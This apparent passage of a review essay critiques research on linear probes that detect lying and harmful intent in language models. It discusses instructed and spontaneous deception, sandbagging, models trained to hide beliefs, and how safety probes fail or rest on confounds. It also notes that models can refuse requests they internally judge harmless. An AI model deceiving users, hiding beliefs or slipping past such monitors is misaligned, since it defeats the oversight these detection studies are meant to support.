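Suppose one instruction pair gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 with two sets of facts, and another pair gives 0.80 and 0.82 with the same facts. The instruction pair then accounts for 99% of the variance in AUROC and the facts for 1%. In the real experiment, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%, leaving 23.6% unexplained. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

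These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. Their instructions described many kinds of conduct, but the training sentences were all factual statements, some of them simple comparisons and others chains of inference. The tests used only 150 examples from three datasets. Still, the results agreed across two models of very different sizes, so the importance of the instructions is probably not specific to one model.

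Natarajan and colleagues varied the type of deception using 16 categories from a 1991 book on human performance edited by Druckman and Bjork. The categories include white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment, bluffing, forgery and overt lies. For each category, an AI model wrote one honest and one dishonest instruction. The honest instruction for concealment is to be open about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context.

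They tested the probes on replies that Gemma wrote itself, in ten datasets drawn from MASK, Liars' Bench and Goldowsky-Dill's work. These are the AUROCs for five of them and the average of all ten:

| Test dataset | Generic honest-dishonest pair | Best of the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
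| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The researchers also wrote 34 instruction pairs that worded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Better general wording added 0.032 to the generic probe's score, while choosing a deception type for each dataset added 0.108.

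### Choosing the best of 16 after the fact

The figure of 0.797 overestimates how well a type-specific probe would do on new data, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same scores they report. Suppose all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset of about 200 examples, a typical size here. Chance would give each measured score a standard deviation of about 0.036, and the highest of 16 independent scores would average about 0.76. The real inflation is probably smaller, since all the probes are scored on the same examples and their errors tend to be correlated.

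Choosing the best probe for each dataset also raises the average score when there is no noise. If one probe scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two datasets and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, each averages 0.7, but choosing the better one for each dataset gives 0.9. This would happen with any varied collection of probes, whether or not their names described the deception in the datasets. A fairer comparison would also choose the best of the 34 general wordings for each dataset.

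In one of two checks, a split-half test, Natarajan and colleagues chose the deception type whose probe did best on half of a dataset, then tested that probe on the other half, over ten random splits. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The rankings therefore partly reflect real differences between probes. They were much less stable on the data about doubling down, where the average correlation between the two halves' rankings was only 0.20. The check accounts for chance but reports ranks instead of a corrected average AUROC. It also requires labeled examples from the dataset being tested, which a company watching for an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have.

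The other check chose the probe for each dataset in advance. The researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 types by instructing the model to show or avoid that behavior, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 types and ranked in the top three for eight. Random ranking would put about three matching probes in the top three, so the probes' names carry some information. But the labels in these datasets again record an instruction, so the check shows that a probe trained on one instruction to evade a question can recognize another, which is easier than recognizing evasion that nobody requested.

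### Sixteen names and four clusters

If the network divided deception as the 1991 taxonomy does, each probe should do especially well on its own type, and the probes should rank other examples differently from one another. But half of the probes tested on their matching type did not rank in the top three. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that many probes scored highly on the same synthetic datasets, including the ones for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that the probes share a signal.

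They also compared how the probes scored all the test examples and grouped probes with similar scores. The 16 types fell into four clusters, while seven control pairs about matters such as jokes and privacy formed a fifth:

| Types in the cluster | Average correlation within it |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
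| Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | Only one probe |

The probes do not cluster by the meanings of their names. Forgery and counterfeit are near-synonyms, and their dishonest instructions both ask for invented evidence, but the forgery probe behaves like the white-lie probe, while the counterfeit probe behaves like none of the others. Their honest instructions differ more, since one asks the model to admit when it cannot verify a claim and the other asks it to cite only real sources. A probe learns the difference between the two instructions in a pair, so changing the honest instruction can change the probe's direction even if the deception stays much the same.

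The activations contain far more information about the test labels than these probes use. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each dataset's labeled examples and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The generic probe's AUROC of 0.374 on MASK's known facts therefore comes from its direction, not from a lack of information in the network. But a probe trained within one dataset can use any cue that correlates with the label there, including differences in the prompts, so the near-perfect scores do not show that the network has a category for each dataset's kind of lie. The smallest dataset also has only 54 examples, with about 11 left for testing.

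### Deceptive intent or a contrast between prompts

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect several kinds of deceptive intent. They argue that changing the instruction, which changes the intent, affects the probe's performance far more than changing the factual sentences, which changes only the content.

The design would produce much the same result even if the model had no representation of intent. Both classes contain the same sentences and the instruction defines the label, so a probe cannot use the facts to predict the label. A probe that only detected traces of which prompt was used would also depend heavily on the prompts and little on the facts. The control probes form a separate cluster, which is some evidence that the deception pairs have something in common, but what they share could be a broader contrast between good and bad conduct.

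In one of Natarajan's examples, the prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing, tells it to protect the company's reputation, and has a customer ask whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The generic probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may flag true statements as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

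Von Klinski and colleagues tested this kind of explanation more directly. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half as an ordinary assistant and half as characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-pair probe separated true replies from false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But in this test, every false reply followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt. When the researchers placed both the true and the false reply after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

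That drop depends partly on their definition of a lie, since a probe could be tracking the character's beliefs instead. In another of their tests, which has no character, the model must answer a sum in square brackets, and the choices are a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The probe's AUROC for the correct answer was 0.170, so it usually gave a higher deception score to the answer that broke the formatting rule. A good part of what this probe detects is therefore disobedience to instructions, as one might expect from training data in which true sentences come after an instruction to be dishonest.

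Other probes failed the same test, including ones trained on factual statements in ordinary conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. The new probe scored 0.976 when both replies followed the same character prompt and 1.000 on the formatting test. But its labels record factual correctness, so it was not trained to detect misleading omissions. The researchers expect to find other confounders. One earlier probe passed all three of their confounder tests on Gemma 4 but scored 0.171 with the shared character prompts.

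Training on a wider range of dishonest instructions does not reliably solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes on Natarajan's more varied prompts and tested them on a broad set of prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen3.5-27B. These probes mixed several kinds of instruction, so the result is little evidence for or against training on one kind chosen to match a known threat.

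### Instructed and spontaneous deception

A deployed model that deceives a user usually does so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt gave the model a scenario and a relevant fact. Some prompts also told it to be honest, to fabricate an answer or to omit information, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham labeled the instructed replies by their instruction and used another language model to label the spontaneous ones by their content.

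Probes trained on spontaneous deception separated honest from deceptive replies in the instructed data with 98.0% balanced accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% on the spontaneous data, compared with 93.4% for one trained on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two situations had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, while unrelated directions would give about 0.01. So the two kinds of deception seem to share something in the activations.

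The asymmetry is harder to interpret because the labeling rule changed along with the situation. A probe trained on instructed deception can succeed by detecting the instruction, while a probe trained on spontaneous deception has to detect some property of the reply that the judge also used. Luikham suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have made the spontaneous-deception probes rely less on features specific to one setting.

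*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated prompted deception from honest replies almost perfectly but did little better than chance on much spontaneous deception, although the lies it missed were subtle.

Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide particular behaviors or beliefs, such as a belief about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies about trivia and 0.52 on these models. The probe also performed at chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, so for that secret, the kind of lie explains the failure better than whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. Part of the failure comes from the threshold, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 on the trained models.

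### Fabrication and omission

Luikham also trained probes to distinguish three classes: fabrication, omission and honesty. The table gives the share of each class that they labeled correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

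The instructed probe classified nearly all honest replies as honest but missed most spontaneous deception of either type. This looks much worse than the 89.3% for separating honest from deceptive replies, but the results aren't directly comparable because the honest-versus-deceptive probe was trained on the last token of the prompt and the three-class probe on the reply. The three-class results are still a reason not to assume that instructions to fabricate and omit produce the same categories as spontaneous fabrication and omission.

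Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. No type of training data was best throughout. When Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had to convince a user that it had some property, such as being human, probes trained on exaggerations did best about a fifth of the way through the model, while those trained on fabrications did best two thirds of the way through. Probes trained on all three types together were never the best. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact rankings deserve little weight.

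In one part of Liars' Bench, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous although it has shown that it knows. Logistic regression probes trained only on fabrications scored far below chance there, with AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from direct fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects something that usually accompanies deception but accompanies honesty here. For example, a false denial resembles a proper refusal, while an honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge. Probes trained on this dataset's own labels reached about 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to distinguish false denials from honest answers.

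### When steering and detection come apart

Luikham also added deception directions to Llama's activations to see whether they changed its replies. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication and omission. In the scenarios with only an incentive to deceive, adding the instructed direction from the last token of the prompt raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8. Subtracting it lowered the omission score from 49.7 to 17.4. In a small set of scenarios, the deception directions made 86% to 97% of fabricated replies honest, compared with about a third for random directions.

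The same token was almost useless for detecting spontaneous deception. A probe trained and tested on that token had a balanced accuracy of 53%, compared with 93.4% for a probe that used the reply. Whether the model will deceive may not be determined by the end of the prompt, even though adding the instructed direction at that point can make it deceive. Adding the direction could work much like adding the instruction itself.

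At the last prompt token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Steering with either direction could make the model more or less deceptive. Luikham measured these similarities a few layers after the steering layers, so the directions may have been more similar where steering was applied. Still, a direction's ability to cause deception is weak evidence that it corresponds to the model's own category of deception, or that a probe using it would catch lies.

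### Whether the outputs deserve the label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. Before calling its behavior strategic, we would want evidence that it changes with what the listener already believes.

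Researchers also disagree about whether false statements made in role-play count as deception. In one MASK example, the system prompt tells the model to play a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist might. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, while Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the model can recognize its statements as false, but it doesn't show that the model meant to deceive, since an actor can also recognize that lines in a play are false.

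A prompt can also change the belief that a label depends on. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after MASK's role-play prompts, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always got Gemini to identify itself as Google's model. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what Gemini believed. If so, "I am Qwen" would be an honest mistake, but a benchmark that took the model's belief from a neutral conversation would label it a lie.

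Researchers who look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent don't have to establish intent, but they still need to know what the model believes and whether it treats the conversation as fiction. They also need correct answers to compare with its replies. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check the part of Liars' Bench in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The checker disagreed with the benchmark's answer for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checker can be wrong too, but errors on this scale could hide real differences between probes.

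Cooney and colleagues' remedy is to use models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One such model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings in a French translation, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. This contradiction is much better evidence of a lie than a wrong answer alone. But relying on it makes the test circular, as they acknowledge, because establishing the hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test can include only lies that some method has exposed, so a probe's score may not predict how well it detects lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning.

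## Harmful-intent probes and the categories of safety policies

Unlike deception labels, which depend on what a model believes, labels for harm depend on a written policy, and a request that breaks one organization's rules may be acceptable under another's. Researchers train harmful-intent probes to recognize harmful requests from a model's activations, usually so that a service can block them. The probes often separate harmful from harmless requests very well, but so do many different directions in the same activations, so it is hard to know whose definition of harm a probe has learned.

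### Policies that draw the line in different places

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, list the categories of three public policies for labeling harmful content. AEGIS, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has 13 categories, BeaverTails has 14 and PKU-SafeRLHF has 19. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF share a lead author, yet only BeaverTails has a category for controversial political topics, and only PKU-SafeRLHF has categories for copyright and environmental damage. Judging by the category names, three requests would fall under the policies like this:

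| Request | AEGIS | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why won't this damn printer connect?" | Profanity | Perhaps Hate Speech, Offensive Language | No category |
| The best arguments for one side of the abortion debate | No category, unless Needs Caution applies | Controversial Topics, Politics | No category |
| How to get into an ex-partner's social media account | Privacy, or Criminal Planning | Privacy Violation | Cybercrime |

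The printer question breaks the AEGIS policy but is acceptable under PKU-SafeRLHF, so a probe's training data would have opposite labels for it under the two policies. All three policies cover the request about the ex-partner's account, but under different headings.

Some developers acknowledge that their categories are a choice. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for harmful prompts, states that its taxonomy reflects one deployment policy, not harm in general, and advises operators with other policies to relabel the data. The filter in *SingGuard* (2026) has 27 categories by default, but operators can narrow, expand or replace them while it is running.

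Annotators disagree even when they share a policy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) attributes some of this disagreement to ambiguous wording and some to differences in people's values. The label also depends on whether annotators judge a prompt alone or together with the reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of prompts were labeled malicious, but only 509 of 6,000 drew an unsafe reply from any of seven models. Two people and a language model all gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs.

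Asking a model for its policy doesn't establish where its boundary lies. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that four models gave four different types of rule when asked about copyright infringement. The stated rule of OpenAI's o4-mini was to refuse all such requests, but its consistency score, which compares a model's stated rule with its behavior, was only 0.59.

### One probe for each of 55 kinds of harm

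*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories in a dataset called CategoricalHarmfulQA. The subcategories include racial hate, weapons and employment scams, but also tax planning, which none of the three policies above lists as a harm. Each probe learned to separate 10 prompts in its subcategory from 10 ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. All 55 probes used the same 10 instructions.

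The main experiments used the attention updates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every token. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, with little difference between subcategories. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes into one detector by taking the highest score, and tested it on 100 harmful requests and 100 school mathematics problems from other datasets. The detector's accuracy averaged 65% across layers, where guessing would give 50%. This is a poor result, since mathematics problems look nothing like harmful requests.

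To find out how much the 55 directions have in common, Shah and colleagues computed their effective rank. They arranged the directions in a matrix and calculated its singular values s₁ to s₅₅, from largest to smallest. The square of each value measures how much of the directions' total squared length lies along one of 55 perpendicular axes. The effective rank K is the number of axes needed to account for a chosen share τ:

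K = smallest m for which (s₁² + … + s_m²) / (s₁² + … + s₅₅²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second-to-last, K was 1 with τ set at 0.95, meaning that a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the total. Shah and colleagues concluded that the harmful subcategories occupy a space with very few dimensions.

### What the 55 directions share

The shared safe class could produce this result on its own. Suppose each probe's direction is the average activation for its subcategory minus the average for the safe prompts. It then has two parts:

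w_k = c + d_k

Here c is what all the harmful prompts share that the 10 safe prompts lack, and d_k is what is particular to subcategory k. Suppose c has length 5, and every d_k has length 1 and is perpendicular to c and to all the others. The largest axis then accounts for (55 × 25 + 1) / (55 × 26), or 96%, of the total. The effective rank is 1, even though each of the 55 subcategories has its own direction. Shah's probes learned their weights gradually instead of subtracting averages, but they were also trained to separate every subcategory from the same 10 safe prompts.

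The part that all 55 directions share could be a difference in style or length between the questions in CategoricalHarmfulQA and the instructions in Alpaca, rather than harm. Any peculiarity of the 10 safe prompts also affects every direction in the same way. The highest-scoring words suggest that something like this happened, since the names "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield" were among the top ten for both weapons and data theft but have nothing to do with either.

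A simple control would be to train 55 probes for harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same 10 prompts. If their effective rank were also 1, the harm probes' rank of 1 would come from the experiment's design. Training each harm probe to separate its subcategory from the other 54 would be a better way to look for distinctions between kinds of harm.

Each direction is also based on very few independent examples. Tokens from one prompt share a topic and a style, so the hundreds of tokens in 20 prompts are not hundreds of independent observations. Shah and colleagues reserved 10% of the data for testing. If they split it by prompt, each probe was tested on only two of its 20 prompts. If they split it by token, a probe could succeed by using features specific to prompts in its training data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling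 of so few prompts, which makes either problem worse.

Shah and colleagues also grouped the 55 directions by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, averaged 0.0003 across layers. This result doesn't support the dataset's taxonomy, but it is only weak evidence against it, because with only 10 prompts per subcategory, chance differences could hide any real grouping.

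Steering Llama's activations away from the dominant direction nearly eliminated unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests, which shows that the direction affects the model's behavior. But the researchers used Llama Guard, a safety classifier with its own list of 11 categories, to decide which replies were unsafe. They therefore used one taxonomy to find the direction and another to measure its effect, and the result does not show that the direction follows the boundary of either.

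### Two directions that both detect harm

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and tested the directions partly on datasets not used in training. The 12 small models tested came from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-trained version and a version modified to stop refusing requests. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982.

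For the four instruction-trained models, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of extracting activations from the same prompts. One uses the activation at the last token, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's message. The other looks at all the tokens and keeps the largest value of each number in the activation. The directions from the two methods were about 73° apart on average, where unrelated directions would be close to 90° apart. Llorente-Saguer then tested each direction on the activations from the other method:

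| Model | Angle | Largest-value direction, own activations | Largest-value direction, last-token activations | Last-token direction, own activations | Last-token direction, largest-value activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78° | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72° | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77° | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63° | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.985 |

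The AUROCs after swapping activations range from about 0.91 to 0.99, so two directions can both detect harmful prompts well without resembling each other.

Such results are possible whenever the two classes differ along more than one axis. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts. If d is the gap between their averages in standard deviations, then:

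AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the gap is 3 along each of two perpendicular axes, each axis has an AUROC of Φ(2.12), or 0.983. Halfway between them, the gap is 3√2, or 4.24, and the AUROC is 0.999. Every direction between the axes scores at least 0.983, so a high score cannot single out one direction as the harm concept. One axis might reflect a dangerous topic and the other a wish to hurt someone. A historian's question about poison gas would score high on the first and low on the second, but a dataset without such questions would not reveal the difference.

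The wide angle doesn't prove that the models have two concepts of harm, because the two methods summarize the prompt differently. One keeps the largest value of each number in the activations across the prompt's tokens, which produces a vector that may not match the activation at any single token. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the methods capture one feature in two ways or two separate features.

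In a further test, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions to what remained. The largest-value method's AUROC changed by at most 0.02, while the last-token method's fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each method concentrates the harm signal in a single direction. However, the removed direction was the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation. Removing it makes the two averages identical in the training data, so a large drop was likely even if the network spread the information over many directions. When Shah and colleagues removed directions that they had not calculated from averages, new probes were still 87% accurate.

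Directions with similar AUROCs can also detect very different shares of harmful prompts at a low false-alarm rate. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-trained version, it had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the instruction-trained version's own direction. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the base version's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while the instruction-trained version's own direction caught 75.1%.

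A probe with a good average score can also do poorly on borderline prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models had similar AUROCs on later versions, even though the safety direction had rotated by up to 35°. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

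Part of the separation may come from features unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts used for training all ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones almost never did. Punctuation alone could separate them with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed it before fitting any directions. Wu and Wei found that a classifier using only word counts could predict the labels in many public safety datasets, so they built pairs of requests that share most of their wording, such as one about printing banknotes and one about printing stage money.

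### Harmfulness and refusal

A model trained for safety usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In a dataset of such cases, the labels "harmful" and "refused" mark the same requests, so the data can't distinguish a probe for harm from a probe for refusal. For example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in 2024 using the same calculation as the last-token direction in Llorente-Saguer's comparison. The angle between the two methods' directions may therefore partly reflect a difference between recognizing harm and preparing to refuse.

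Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and tested them by steering. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classifies as harmless. A policy that labels every request "allow" or "refuse" does not distinguish between refusing a request and judging it harmful.

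Results from Llorente-Saguer's modified models support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Removing the models' tendency to refuse changed the AUROC for detecting harmful prompts by no more than 0.003. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two as separable directions.

The steering results are better evidence of a model's own distinction than a high probe score, because the two directions affect behavior differently. But Zhao and colleagues tested only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results also do not show where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies in these models, so they cannot show whether it is closer to the boundary in AEGIS or the one in PKU-SafeRLHF.

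### Comparing probes under two policies

No published experiment appears to have labeled the same prompts under two safety policies and compared the resulting probes, as Kulmizev and colleagues did for grammar. Wu and Wei come closest, with a policy dataset that pairs each piece of content with two clauses from one policy, one that it violates and one that it does not. A request to hack an ex-partner's account, for example, appears once with the clause on cybercrime and once with the clause on physical harm. The content is equally harmful both times, so a probe that detects only general harm cannot tell the two versions apart.

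Probe error (1 − AUROC) on this task fell as models got larger in all five model families tested. Larger models' activations therefore carry clearer information about whether content violates a clause in the prompt. This suggests that a model may be able to apply whichever policy it reads, in addition to any general category of harm it has. But both clauses always come from the same policy, so the task does not test which of two policies fits a model better.

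Tests on new datasets provide indirect evidence. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) trained harm directions on labels from the WildGuardMix dataset. Directions from different random portions of the data were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.97. A classifier based on them had F1 scores of 85 to 88 on WildGuardMix, but only 68 to 73 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Two of four independent safety classifiers did better on OpenAI's dataset than on WildGuardMix, so it isn't simply harder. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that its harms are less explicit and its style is different. Its labeling policy could also be responsible for the lower scores, but the prompts differ too, so the scores can't separate these causes.

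A direct test would be to label one set of prompts under both AEGIS and PKU-SafeRLHF, train a probe on the prompts where the labels agree, and apply it to those where they differ. If the probe gave the printer question a high harm score, for example, that would suggest the model's own category is closer to AEGIS's than to PKU-SafeRLHF's, provided that swearing was equally common in the harmful and harmless training prompts.
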